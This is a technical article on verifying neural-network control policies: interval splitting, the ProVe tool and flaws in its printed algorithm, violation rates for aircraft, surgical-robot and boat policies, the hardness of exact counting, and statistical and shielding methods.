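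α,β-CROWN came first in both 2025 and 2026. In 2025, NeuralSAT was second and PyRAT third. NeuralSAT uses a technique from logic solvers, recording why a branch failed so that it can skip others that would fail for the same reason. PyRAT uses zonotopes, which write each neuron as a sum of shared terms, so whatever two outputs have in common cancels when one is subtracted from the other. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track. A newcomer called vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, settled 3,108.

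The ACAS Xu results are the most relevant to policies. The benchmark has 186 tasks, 141 of which compare outputs. Each task has a time limit of 116 seconds, whereas the original runs took from seconds to days. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 tasks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The results of two simpler entrants show roughly how much each component contributes.

| Tool | Method | Proofs (of 139) | Counterexamples (of 47) |
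|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear relaxation with branch and bound | 139 | 47 |
| Agate | Plain intervals with splitting of the input box | 85 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | Linear relaxation without splitting | 54 | 38 |

Plain intervals with splitting proved more cases than tighter bounds without splitting, and combining tighter bounds with splitting proved far more than either. These results compare whole programs, so they are only rough evidence about the methods. Agate is an early version by a single developer, and a late bug invalidated all its counterexamples. SuperSimple is a deliberately minimal baseline that ran on a machine without a GPU.

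A tool can also score highly without being sound. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong or unsupported answers for NeuralSAT, 58 for another established tool, nnenum, and one for α,β-CROWN. SobolBox estimates output ranges from samples and optimisation, much as the Verona group's semi-formal method did, and its developer calls its proofs unsound. It reported 115 proofs on ACAS Xu without a recorded error, but gave two wrong answers on an image-generation benchmark.

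Large networks remain difficult. α,β-CROWN settled 38 of 60 tasks with image classifiers that researchers had trained to be verifiable and had chosen partly for their difficulty. Most policies are far smaller, but their safety rules cover far larger input regions than slight alterations of an image do. The closest match in the competition is a set of twelve tasks about control systems with two to six state variables, where the property must hold over the entire state space. Three tools settled all twelve. SuperSimple found the six counterexamples but, without splitting, proved none of the six true properties.

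## How does splitting the input region settle undecided cases?

When the bounds leave a box undecided, a verifier can cut it into smaller boxes and check each one. If the same output is larger on every smaller box, it is larger on the whole box.

Splitting helps with both loose bounds and overlapping exact ranges. As the box shrinks, so do the computed intervals and their excess width. The exact ranges shrink too, since a small box contains only states that are close together, so Moore's rule compares outputs only at nearby states. For example, the outputs x and x + 0.5 have overlapping ranges on [0, 1]. On the first quarter of that interval, the ranges are [0, 0.25] and [0.5, 0.75], which leaves a gap of 0.25, as on the other three quarters.

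In exact arithmetic, enough splitting proves every true ordering. Suppose y'' is larger than y' everywhere on a box. A ReLU network is continuous and the box is closed, so there is a smallest lead m, and it is positive. Let the computed intervals on some sub-box be [a, b] for y' and [c, d] for y'', and take any state x in it. Then b is at most y'(x) + (b − a), and c is at least y''(x) − (d − c). Subtracting gives

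c − b ≥ m − (b − a) − (d − c).

The rule succeeds once the widths of the two intervals add up to less than m. By the radius formula, these widths are at most a constant times the longest side of the sub-box, so they become small enough after finitely many halvings. The theorem about the three labelled points −2, 0 and 2 does not rule this out, because it concerns a single interval pass over each region. For example, splitting [−0.8, 0.8] at 0 makes the interval bounds for 1 − |x| exact on both halves.

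### The ProVe algorithm

ProVe, the tool that Corsi and colleagues presented in 2021, takes a trained network, a box, a property and a minimum size ε. It keeps a list of sub-boxes, which at first contains only the whole box, and works in rounds:

1. Cut every sub-box on the list in two along one of the inputs.
2. Propagate intervals through the network for each sub-box.
3. Compare the output intervals with Moore's rule.
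4. Take the proved and violated sub-boxes off the list, and add the volume of the violated ones to a running total.
5. If any sub-boxes are left, start another round with them.

When the list is empty, ProVe returns the violated sub-boxes and their share of the original volume. If that share is zero, the property counts as proved.

A program that copied the printed pseudocode literally would lose the violated sub-boxes found in earlier rounds, because the pseudocode resets their list every round. A second listing, in Corsi's doctoral thesis *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), also leaves out step 4's removal of decided sub-boxes, so a program that followed it would never stop normally.

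### The example network

To keep the arithmetic short, halve both sides each time, so that an undecided square becomes four smaller ones. Take a square with side w whose lower left corner is (p, q). The bounds on h1 are p + q and p + q + 2w. Call the lower bound on h2 L, which is ReLU(p − q − w). Then the upper bound of y0 is p + q + 2w − L and the lower bound of y1 is p + q + L + 0.6, so y1 leads by at least

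0.6 + 2L − 2w.

Since L is never negative, Moore's rule is certain to succeed once w is below 0.3.

| Side of the squares | Squares evaluated | Smallest lead from the bounds | Squares proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1.4 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 4 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.1 | 16 |

The proof takes 1 + 4 + 16 = 21 evaluations, which is inefficient for this network because bounding the difference y1 − y0 directly proved the property in one pass.

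Bounding the difference gained nothing on the second network, with outputs y0 = h2 and y1 = h1 + 0.1, so splitting is needed. At side 1/2, the rule proves that y1 is larger on the two upper squares but leaves the two lower ones undecided. The only undecided squares after that are 4 at side 1/4 and 8 at side 1/8, all along the bottom edge, where y1's lead falls to its minimum of 0.1. At side 1/16, the rule decides all the remaining squares. Setting aside decided squares early keeps the total to 61 evaluations, whereas a full grid at side 1/16 has 256 squares.

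### Sub-boxes that never resolve

If the constant in the first network's y1 changes from 0.6 to −0.6, the difference y1 − y0 becomes 2·h2 − 0.6, which is positive only where x1 − x2 is greater than 0.3. The two outputs are equal on the line x1 − x2 = 0.3. The ordering holds on one side and fails on the other, so a square that the line crosses stays undecided, and some of its parts do too, however often the verifier splits it.

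| Side of the squares | Squares in the full grid | Undecided under Moore's rule | Crossed by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 16 | 10 | 5 |
| 1/8 | 64 | 22 | 11 |
| 1/16 | 256 | 46 | 23 |
| 1/32 | 1,024 | 90 | 45 |
| 1/64 | 4,096 | 178 | 89 |

Each halving roughly doubles the number of undecided squares, although their share of the area falls from 63% to 4% over the series of halvings. Half of them are undecided only because Moore's rule is too weak. Bounding the difference between the outputs directly would settle that half and leave exactly the squares that the line crosses, but the number of those squares also doubles with each halving.

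With n inputs, the states where the outputs are equal usually form a surface of n − 1 dimensions. The number of sub-boxes of side w that this surface crosses grows roughly as (1/w)^(n − 1), so halving every side multiplies the number by about 2^(n − 1). That factor is 2 for the example network, 16 for the five inputs of ACAS Xu, and 2,048 for the twelve inputs of the robot-navigation policy that Corsi and colleagues tested. If one output is larger throughout the box, no such surface crosses it and the factor does not apply. The amount of computation then depends on how small the lead gets and how much of the box has a small lead.

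A cleverer way of splitting is unlikely to remove this growth in general, because listing every region of a box on which a property holds is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem in NP. The tool ε-ProVe, by Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, therefore gives an approximate answer with a statistical guarantee. The code repository *ProbVerNet* contains several successors to ProVe, including ε-ProVe. The latest successor is from 2026.

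### What the minimum size means

ProVe uses the parameter ε to stop splitting at that surface. Corsi and colleagues set ε to the manufacturer's specified precision for the robot's lidar, a laser distance sensor. For the robotic arm, they used 2 degrees, the angle a joint turns in one step. The idea is that if every reading is a multiple of ε, the policy never receives the values in between, so only finitely many states in a box matter.

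Corsi's thesis describes a way of splitting that ends at single points. The program splits an interval at its midpoint if that is a multiple of ε. Otherwise, the lower half ends at the next multiple below the midpoint and the upper half starts at the next multiple above it. With ε = 0.1, the interval [0, 0.1] should therefore split into the single points 0 and 0.1. The thesis prints the first of these as [0.0, 0.1], the original interval, but this must be a slip, since the splitting would then never end. At a single point both output intervals have zero width, so the rule compares two numbers, and a tie counts as a violation if the test is d ≤ a.

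A property that ProVe proves in this way may hold only at multiples of ε. The narrow spike that made the ordering fail at x1 = 0.501 lies between 0.50 and 0.51, so a run with ε = 0.01 could miss it. Missing it does no harm if the sensor can only report hundredths. But a sensor's stated precision may describe its measurement error, and a lidar that is accurate to a centimetre may still report millimetres. The navigation policy also receives the direction of its target, which is not a raw reading and need not fall on the lidar's grid.

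In the worst case, splitting continues down to single points, of which there are (1/ε + 1)^n, or about 10²⁴ with twelve inputs and ε = 0.01. The thesis's memory bound grows in the same way, but its bound on running time is far larger, with the square of the number of rounds in the exponent. The larger bound seems to be an algebra mistake, because if the number of sub-boxes doubles each round, the total over all rounds is less than twice the number in the last one.

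### The splitting matrix and its gap

To split thousands of sub-boxes at once on a GPU, ProVe does it by matrix multiplication. Each row of a matrix A describes one sub-box by listing the lower and upper limit of every input. The unit square is the row (0, 1, 0, 1). ProVe multiplies A by a matrix B that has twice as many columns as rows, and the result has both halves of each sub-box side by side. A cut through the middle of x1 turns the row above into

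(0, 0.5, 0, 1, 0.5, 1, 0, 1).

Reading this as two rows of four numbers gives the two halves. For the five inputs of ACAS Xu, B has 10 × 20 entries, so a split takes 200 multiplications per sub-box, compared with about 26,000 for an interval pass. However, a single B must cut every sub-box on the list along the same input.

The matrix printed in the 2021 paper does not cut at the midpoint, however. Most of B consists of two identity matrices, and the entries that do the cutting are 0.5, 0.5 − ε, 0.5 and 0.5 + ε. Multiplying them out for an input with the limits a and b gives the halves

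[a, (a + b)/2 − εb] and [(a + b)/2 + εb, b].

The two halves leave out a strip of width 2εb between them. The inputs run from 0 to 1, so b is positive and so is the width. With ε = 0.01, the first split of [0, 1] gives [0, 0.49] and [0.51, 1]. The missing strip contains 0.50, which the sensor can report because it is a multiple of ε. The strip also contains the whole spike at 0.501, and later rounds would not cover it.

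If ProVe splits [0, 1] three times along the same input with ε = 0.01, the strips it leaves out total 9.9% of the range. The bounds on each sub-box are still correct, but the sub-boxes no longer cover the original box, so the algorithm as printed is not sound.

It is unclear whether this affected any published result. In the 2020 paper by Corsi and colleagues, the halves met exactly at the midpoint. The thesis reprints the 2021 matrix, but its proof that no multiple of ε is lost is about the rounding rule, which is a different operation. Neither the 2021 paper nor the thesis makes clear which of the two the experiments used. An easy fix is to put 0.5 in all four places, stop splitting a side once it is shorter than ε, and report whatever remains as undecided. This no longer guarantees a verdict for every sub-box, but a "proved" result then covers every state in the box.

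### Was ProVe faster than Neurify?

Corsi and colleagues timed ProVe against Neurify, which uses symbolic intervals and linear relaxation, on 15 standard ACAS Xu properties. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify took 25,527, which is 21.9 times as long. The table shows the two properties on which ProVe spent the most time, followed by the four on which it was slower than Neurify.

| Property | Neurify (seconds) | ProVe (seconds) | Neurify's time divided by ProVe's |
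|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,037 | 345 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 19,352 | 340 | 57 |
| 4 | 114 | 132 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 4.9 | 11.5 | 0.43 |
| 11 | 0.51 | 5.79 | 0.09 |
| 12 | 8.82 | 8.86 | 1.00 |

The headline speed-up depends heavily on property 2, which accounts for three quarters of Neurify's time. Without it the speed-up is about 7.5, and the median over the 15 properties is 4.3. Neurify's time for property 15 is probably a misprint. The paper gives 1,136.55 seconds for Neurify, 8.22 for ProVe and a speed-up of 16.61, which fits a Neurify time of 136.55 seconds. With that time, the overall speed-up without property 2 drops to about 6.2.

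Neurify's time on property 2 is hard to interpret. A year earlier, the same group had reported that Neurify took 240 seconds on the ACAS property numbered 2, about one-eightieth of the later time. The two papers do not show that the networks and settings were the same, so the earlier time can't simply replace the later one. But a gap this large is a good reason not to rely on the total.

The hardware also differed. ProVe ran on a desktop computer's graphics card, an NVIDIA 2070, while Neurify is written for ordinary processors. Corsi and colleagues did not report a run of ProVe without the graphics card, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the card and how much from the algorithm. For an engineer who owns such a card, elapsed time matters most, and the comparison is fair in that sense, but it doesn't show that plain intervals need less computation than tighter bounds.

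Verifiers have improved a lot since Neurify came out in 2018. In the 2026 competition, the best tools settled every ACAS Xu task, while plain intervals with splitting, ProVe's approach, left more than a third of the true properties unproved.

### Which input to split

A verifier that splits the region along one input at a time must choose which input to split. Corsi's thesis compares three rules: pick an input at random, pick the one with the widest interval ("biggest-first"), or pick the one with the most influence on the output ("best-first"). Best-first estimates influence using only the absolute values of the first-layer weights.

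The test used CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. Corsi reduced it to two inputs, the pole's angle and velocity, and checked that the cart moves right when the pole is falling right. Biggest-first did best of the three rules, finding many sub-boxes to remove at the 13th split, about six splits before the others. After 21 splits it needed over 90% less memory than a run that removes nothing until the end. But the test covered only one property with two inputs, and experiments by Corsi and colleagues in 2020 had found no significant improvement over random choice.

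In the second example network, the number of evaluations depends heavily on which input is split. Moore's rule can prove which output is larger on a sub-box touching the bottom edge only if the sub-box's x1 side is shorter than 0.1. Always splitting x1 therefore takes 31 evaluations, while biggest-first takes 59 because it also splits x2. Always splitting x2 never finishes. The first-layer weights don't show which input to split, since both inputs have weights of magnitude 1 into both hidden neurons.

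### Cutting along other directions

All three rules cut parallel to the axes, but the second network has a natural boundary along the diagonal x1 = x2, where the sign of a hidden neuron's sum changes. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, split the input region along such boundaries. (A hyperplane is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and so on.)

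One example is a small network that computes max(x, y) as ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x) for inputs between 0 and 1. The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. Interval propagation gives an upper bound of 2, and symbolic intervals with a linear relaxation give 1.5. Repeatedly halving the range of x doesn't prove the property. With x in [7/8, 1] and y in [0, 1], the relaxation still gives an upper bound of 10/9, and the bound stays above 1 after any number of further halvings. This is partly because the output reaches 1, which leaves no margin. If the limit were 1.01, enough halvings would prove it.

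Their tool, DCut, instead picks a neuron whose sum could be positive or negative, here the second one, and cuts along y − x = 0. It rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to one of the new axes, and uses a linear program to find the range of each new input. Then it bounds the network on each side, keeping any tighter neuron bounds from earlier steps. On the side where y ≥ x, the second ReLU leaves its input unchanged, so the output is x + (y − x) = y, which is at most 1. On the other side the output is x, and this one cut settles the property. In general a cut can produce three parts, because the verifier may have only a lower and an upper linear bound on the neuron's sum. The third part is the region where these bounds don't determine the sum's sign.

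DCut's splitting resembles branch and bound on neurons, which also fixes one sign at a time. But DCut turns each sign condition into new limits on the inputs, so its linear programs contain only the inputs and the cuts made so far, not the whole network.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut on ACAS Xu with ReluVal, which halves one input at a time. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of the cases, and in one case it proved 64 subproblems where ReluVal proved 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of the cases, because solving the linear programs takes time. The direction of the cuts may not fully explain the reduction in subproblems, because DCut also differs from ReluVal in using Neurify's linear relaxation and storing earlier bounds. Running DCut with the same relaxation and stored bounds but ordinary halving would separate these effects.

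## How much of the region breaks the property, and what have tests found?

A policy may follow a safety rule in most of a box and break it in one corner. Splitting can't prove the rule for such a box, but it can show how large the corner is. A plain "no" doesn't distinguish a policy that fails almost everywhere from one that fails at a single point, so Corsi and colleagues introduced two measures in their 2020 paper, the violation rate and the safe rate.

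### The violated, proved and undecided shares

The violation rate v is the fraction of the box's volume covered by sub-boxes on which the verifier has shown that the property fails. The safe rate s is the fraction covered by sub-boxes on which it has proved the property. The remaining fraction, u = 1 − v − s, is undecided. If the bounds are sound, the true fraction of the box on which the property fails lies between v and v + u.

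The example network shows how these shares develop. With the constant −0.6 in y1, the ordering fails wherever x1 − x2 is at most 0.3, which is exactly 75.5% of the unit square. Moore's rule gives the following shares as the squares get smaller:

| Side of the squares | Violation rate | Safe rate | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 37.5% | 0% | 62.5% |
| 1/8 | 56.3% | 9.4% | 34.4% |
| 1/16 | 64.5% | 17.6% | 18.0% |
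| 1/32 | 70.7% | 20.5% | 8.8% |
| 1/64 | 73.6% | 22.0% | 4.3% |

The violation rate approaches the true share from below, so a verifier that stops early underestimates it. Corsi and colleagues' formal definition (2021) counts only regions in which every output breaks the property, as in the table. But *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Corsi, Amir and colleagues, 2024) describes the same tool, ProVe, as over-approximating the unsafe region. That would be correct if undecided sub-boxes counted as violated, which at a side of 1/16 would give 82.4% instead of 64.5%.

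The two conventions agree only if nothing is left undecided, as when ProVe splits down to single grid points. The safe rate is then 100% minus the violation rate, which is how the 2021 paper uses it. If a verifier stops earlier, readers need both rates.

### Volume and probability

The violation rate can be lower than the probability that the policy breaks the property in operation, although three papers from the Verona group (on ProVe, the surgical robot and the boat) state that it is an upper bound on that probability. For example, if the violating region takes up 1% of the box but contains half the states that the robot actually visits in the box, the violation rate is 1%, but the policy breaks the property in 50% of the visited states.

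The two numbers are related by

probability of failure = v × k,

where k is the density of visits in the violating region divided by the average density of visits in the box. In the example k is 50, and in general it can be anything from 0 to 1/v. If the states are spread evenly over the box, k is 1 and the violation rate equals the probability. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, illustrate the probability reading of the violation rate with inputs drawn in this way. The upper bound holds only if k is at most 1.

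Verifying the network does not reveal k, which also depends on the surroundings and on the policy's earlier actions. For example, the rule for obstacles within 7 centimetres on the right covers a whole box of inputs, but a robot following a wall at 6 centimetres spends nearly all its time in a thin slice of that box. If the violations are in that slice, k is large.

In the more careful 2020 paper, Corsi and colleagues warned that the rates do not measure the true probability of a violation, because some states occur more often than others, and that the rates usually give "an upper or lower bound". A year later they claimed only the upper bound. Their evidence was two plots for the pole-balancing task CartPole, one showing the states visited over 10,000 episodes and the other showing the violating states. The policy rarely visited the violating states, so k was small for one policy and one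 property.

In later work, Corsi and colleagues, including some of the same researchers, trained thousands of agents on a grid game and a robot-navigation task. They report that inputs violating the property can be concentrated in small regions that ordinary testing is unlikely to find, and that even a few such inputs can greatly affect safety. These regions also moved unpredictably during training. The researchers therefore compute their "adversarial rate" for separate parts of the input region, so that a map can show where the failures are.

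A more direct remedy is to add up probabilities instead of volumes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) cuts the input region into pieces and classifies them with CROWN, the linear-relaxation method. The total probability of the pieces proved safe is a lower bound on the network's probability of being safe, and 1 minus the total probability of the unsafe pieces is an upper bound. The algorithm stops when the two bounds differ by less than a chosen tolerance. The method requires the probability distribution of the inputs, which is difficult to supply for a policy because its actions influence which states come next.

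### Collision avoidance

Corsi and colleagues' 2021 test on aircraft collision avoidance is usually the most relevant to whether violation rates predict accidents. They trained many networks and selected six that all reached the maximum reward but had very different violation rates. The two properties were that the aircraft must never turn left when an intruder is close on the left, and never turn right when one is close on the right.

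| Violation rate (approximate) | Estimated collisions |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14.21% |
| 40% | 9.34% |
| 30% | 8.22% |
| 20% | 5.04% |
| 10% | 3.71% |
| 5% | 0.72% |

Both columns rank the models in the same order. If the measures were unrelated, this would happen once in 720 cases, so six models are enough to show that the measures are related over this wide range. The models earned equal rewards, so reward alone would not have identified the safer ones.

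The table gives less information about how well a violation rate predicts collisions for a new model. It has only one model at each level, so we can't tell how much collisions vary among models with the same violation rate. Corsi and colleagues also got the collision figures by comparing each model's actions with the correct actions in an existing dataset of safety-critical situations, not by simulating flights. A model that turns towards a nearby intruder breaks the property and probably also disagrees with the dataset, so the two measures partly count the same mistakes.

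A seventh model satisfied all 15 standard ACAS properties but had an estimated collision rate of 0.56%, so satisfying those properties did not rule out collisions. Corsi and colleagues conclude that two simple rules can indicate safety about as well as 15 detailed ones. The similarity between 0.56% and 0.72% is weak evidence for this, because it compares only two models.

Corsi and colleagues also tracked the safe rate during training, for a wheeled robot and a robotic arm. It was high at first because the untrained agents mostly stayed near their starting positions. A high safe rate therefore doesn't show that a policy can do its task. In the 2020 experiments, with five training runs per task, the wheeled robot's safe rate dropped after many successful epochs. Around epoch 25,000, the robot was learning shorter paths that passed closer to obstacles. Such a change can increase both k and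 the violation rate, because the robot spends more time in the boxes that the safety rules cover.

### The surgical robot

Pore and colleagues tested a simulated surgical arm that must grasp the fat covering a kidney and lift it to expose a tumour. At each step the arm moves half a millimetre forwards or backwards along each axis, or stays still. They trained one policy with a penalty for touching an organ or leaving a safe workspace, and another without it. Eleven properties require the arm to stay within the limits of the workspace, five while it approaches the tumour and six while it lifts the fat.

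The mean violation rate was 3.07% with the penalty and 27.02% without it. On four of the properties both policies had a rate of zero. The other seven were:

| Phase and limit | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Approach, lower x | 24.4% | 91.4% |
| Approach, upper x | 0% | 7.6% |
| Approach, lower z | 9.4% | 61.5% |
| Approach, upper z | 0% | 29.8% |
| Lifting, lower x | 0% | 11.3% |
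| Lifting, upper x | 0% | 20.7% |
| Lifting, lower y | 0% | 75.0% |

The most serious result is easy to miss in the mean of 3.07%. The property that requires the arm to stay away from the spinal column has a violation rate of 24.4%, which makes up 72% of the sum used to calculate that mean. The mean gives every property the same weight, regardless of how much harm a violation could do. Pore and colleagues recognise this and suggest weighting the properties in future work. But they write in their abstract that the analysis "guarantees safety with high confidence", which doesn't fit a rate of 24.4% on this property.

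They also trained three policies with penalties for only some of the limits. These had mean violation rates between 14.5% and 19.7%, and two of them reached 100% on a limit they had not been trained to respect. According to the text, all three had a rate of 0% on the limits used in their training, but the table shows two exceptions, with rates of 14.3% and 1.6%.

Training with the penalty barely changed the arm's performance at its task. It exposed an average of 0.41 of the tumour with the penalty and 0.42 without it. The learning curves average four training runs, but each violation rate is a single value with no measure of spread, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. It is more credible that the penalty helped, because the penalised policy did better on all seven properties in the table.

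Pore and colleagues also plotted the violating states alongside the states that the penalised policy visited in 1,000 episodes, and found little overlap. The plot shows only two of the inputs, and the verifier held the others fixed, so violations at other values of those inputs would not appear. The plot is therefore not enough to show that the arm rarely encounters a violation.

### The boat

Marchesini and colleagues trained an autonomous boat to reach targets without hitting obstacles. The best training method brought it to the target in about 95% of attempts. For the value-based version, which picks the action with the highest score, the average violation rates were:

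| Property | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle on the left | 9.3% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
| Obstacle on the right | 3.0% | 4.1% | 0.0% |
| Obstacles on both sides | 7.1% | 6.9% | 3.4% |

A seed is the number that starts the random choices in a training run. The table covers the three most successful of ten runs, and each entry averages several of the best models from one run. The paper gives the number of models per entry as ten in one sentence and five in the table's caption. Models from the same run share a training history, so they are not independent evidence, and the table effectively contains three observations per property.

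The three runs show that policies with similar success can have different violation rates, but they are too few to estimate the rate of a new run, especially since they were the best three of ten. On one property, changing the seed alone moved the boat's rate by 9.3 percentage points, so a difference of a few points between two single surgical policies would mean little. The gap between the surgical means is larger, at 24 points, though the boat and surgical tasks are so different that these figures are only roughly comparable.

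The boat's network also contains an LSTM layer, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. A box limits only the current readings, so the same point in the box can give different outputs depending on that memory. Marchesini and colleagues do not explain what memory contents the verifier assumed. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers networks with this kind of memory.

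### Why exact counting is hard

All these rates come from splitting, which becomes slow when many sub-boxes stay undecided. Marzari and colleagues showed in 2023 that a faster way to compute the exact rate is unlikely to exist. They treat the inputs as points on a fine grid and call the task of counting the violating points #DNN-Verification. The violation rate is this count divided by the number of grid points in the box.

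They proved that the problem is #P-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems of counting solutions.

A small network shows where the difficulty comes from. Let a and b be inputs that can only be 0 or 1, for false and true, and compute

c1 = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) and c2 = 1 − ReLU(a − b).

The value c1 is 1 when "a or b" is true and 0 otherwise, and c2 is 1 when "not a, or b" is true and 0 otherwise. The output c1 + c2 − 1.5 is positive exactly when both statements are true. If the safety property forbids a positive output, the inputs (a, b) that violate it are the two that make both statements true, (0, 1) and (1, 1).

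A logical formula with a hundred variables becomes a network with a hundred inputs in the same way. Marzari and colleagues' proof uses the construction from *Reluplex*, in which each solution of a formula corresponds to exactly one violating input, so a fast method of counting violations would also count the solutions of any such formula.

Their exact algorithm uses a complete verifier to check whether each box contains a violating input and whether it contains a safe one. If the box contains only one kind, it is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. If it contains both, the algorithm cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. Unlike splitting with Moore's rule, it never cuts a box on which the ordering holds everywhere. In their example, a network with two inputs, it found 8,951 violating points out of 10,201 on a grid with a spacing of 0.01, a violation rate of 87.7%.

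Each question is an NP-complete problem, so the method is slow even for small networks. In a later test on networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, exact counting took 234 minutes on one network and 196 on another.

### Estimating the rate from samples

An approximate violation rate is much easier to get. A tester can draw points uniformly at random from the box, run the network on each, and count how many break the property. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 points are enough to estimate the true rate to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence, regardless of how many inputs or neurons the network has.

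Corsi and colleagues argued in 2020 that ordinary testing gives a very imprecise safe rate. They had compared their results with simulated runs, which visit some parts of the box far more than others, so their argument does not apply to points drawn uniformly from the box. In simulated runs, the share of visited states that break the property estimates the probability of failure in operation.

Testing random points cannot show that the violation rate is zero. If none of 38,000 random points breaks the property, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.02%. Some uses also require knowing where the violations are. Researchers have therefore combined sampling with splitting in several ways.

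CountingProVe, from Marzari and colleagues' 2023 paper, computes a guaranteed lower bound on the number of violations. It repeatedly cuts the box in two and keeps one side at random, until the exact algorithm can handle what is left. After s cuts, it multiplies the number of violations found there by 2^s. This estimate is correct on average because the two sides of each cut together contain all the violations and CountingProVe is equally likely to keep either side. It cuts at the median of some sampled violations so that both sides contain similar numbers of violations and the estimates vary less.

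To get a lower bound, it divides each estimate by 2^β for some β > 0, repeats the procedure t times and returns the smallest result. The probability that a non-negative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average is at most 2^(−β), so the same limit applies to the probability that a single reduced estimate is too high. The smallest result is too high only if all t results are, which has a probability of at most 2^(−βt), or about 0.1% with β = 0.1 and t = 100. A lower bound on the violations can show that a policy is unsafe but not that it is safe.

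The semi-formal method from 2020 computes its output bounds from sampled points, so these bounds are too narrow. Corsi and colleagues still report that its safe rates on three ACAS properties differed from Neurify's by less than one percent, and that it ran several times faster than Neurify.

The two findings are compatible. After enough splitting, most sub-boxes lie entirely on one side of the surface where the outputs are equal, and narrow bounds still lead to the right verdict for those sub-boxes. Mistakes occur mainly in the small sub-boxes that the surface crosses. The method can therefore estimate the safe rate well and still wrongly report that it is 100%.

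**Safe regions with a statistical guarantee.** ε-ProVe makes such mistakes measurable. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, start from a result that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. If n random points from a box all satisfy the property, then with confidence

1 − R^n

at least a fraction R of the box satisfies it. With 20 points and a confidence of 95%, R is only about 86%. ε-ProVe uses 3,500 points per sub-box, which is enough for R = 99.5% to hold in up to 10,000 sub-boxes at once with a total confidence of 99.9%.

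The algorithm adds an output neuron for the difference between the two scores, so it does not need Moore's rule. It labels a sub-box safe if the difference is non-negative at every sampled point, and unsafe if the difference is negative at every sampled point. Otherwise, it splits the sub-box. Up to 0.5% of each "safe" sub-box may still break the property, so "safe" is a weaker claim here than "proved".

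The table compares ε-ProVe's safe rates with reference values, which come from exact counting for the two small networks and from a million random points for the others.

| Network | Safe sub-boxes | ε-ProVe | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2 inputs | 335 | 78.50% in 0.4 s | 79.1% in 234 min |
| Small network, 2 inputs | 251 | 43.69% in 0.3 s | 44.46% in 196 min |
| Robot navigation, 22 inputs | 545 | 64.72% in 60.6 s | 67.59% in 0.6 s |
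| ACAS Xu, 5 inputs | 2,462 | 97.47% in 26.9 s | 99.25% in 0.6 s |

For two other networks, ε-ProVe computed a safe rate of 100%, and the verifier VeriNet confirmed that they had no violations. On the larger networks, testing random points gave the rate far faster than ε-ProVe did, so ε-ProVe's benefit there is locating the safe regions.

The theorem behind ε-ProVe also guarantees that the safe sub-boxes cover a minimum share of the truly safe volume, but only if R is greater than 1 − ε^d, where d is the number of inputs and ε the shortest side a sub-box may have. With R = 99.5%, every sub-box must then take up more than 0.5% of the input region, so fewer than 200 fit. All four networks in the table have more than 200 safe sub-boxes, so this guarantee does not apply to them. The evidence that ε-ProVe misses little of the safe volume comes from the comparison in the table, where it fell short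 by at most 2.9 percentage points. The 0.5% limit on violations does not require R to be greater than 1 − ε^d.

In 2025 members of the group continued working on statistical guarantees. *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) studies the preimage, the set of inputs that lead to a given set of outputs. For an output-ordering property, this is the region where the ordering holds, and a compact description of it would avoid lists of thousands of sub-boxes. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) tightens linear relaxation probabilistically. *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation* (Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli, 2025) applies abstract interpretation, the theory of program analysis that also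 underlies interval propagation.

### Using the violating regions at run time

A list of violating sub-boxes can also help while the robot is operating. Corsi and colleagues proposed a simple controller that checks before each action whether the current state lies in one of these sub-boxes and, if so, can prevent the action.

The search must finish before the next action is due. The robotic arm takes about 0.01 seconds to move 2 degrees, and searching the whole list took less time than that at the violation rates measured for the arm. At a violation rate of about 12%, the search would take 1.02 seconds, about 100 times as long as the arm's step. Marchesini and colleagues report that searches for the boat, which makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, took less than 0.09 seconds. The list must also include the undecided sub-boxes, or the controller may miss violations.

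For a rule about a single decision, however, the program doesn't need a list, because it already has the current sensor readings and the network's scores. It can check whether the readings lie in the property's box and the highest score belongs to a forbidden action. If both are true, it can take the best permitted action instead. This takes a few comparisons, whatever the violation rate.

Knowing the regions in advance is more valuable when the check itself is expensive. A shield is a separate program that tests each action against logical requirements and replaces it if necessary. The requirements can cover several time steps, which makes the test costly. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, switch the shield off wherever they have verified that the policy is safe:

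1. ε-ProVe divides the input region into probably safe and unsafe sub-boxes.
2. The complete verifier Marabou checks the probably safe ones and moves any that contain a violation to the unsafe list.
3. A clustering algorithm merges the unsafe sub-boxes into fewer, larger regions, which may include some safe states.
4. During operation, the shield runs only when the state is in one of these regions.

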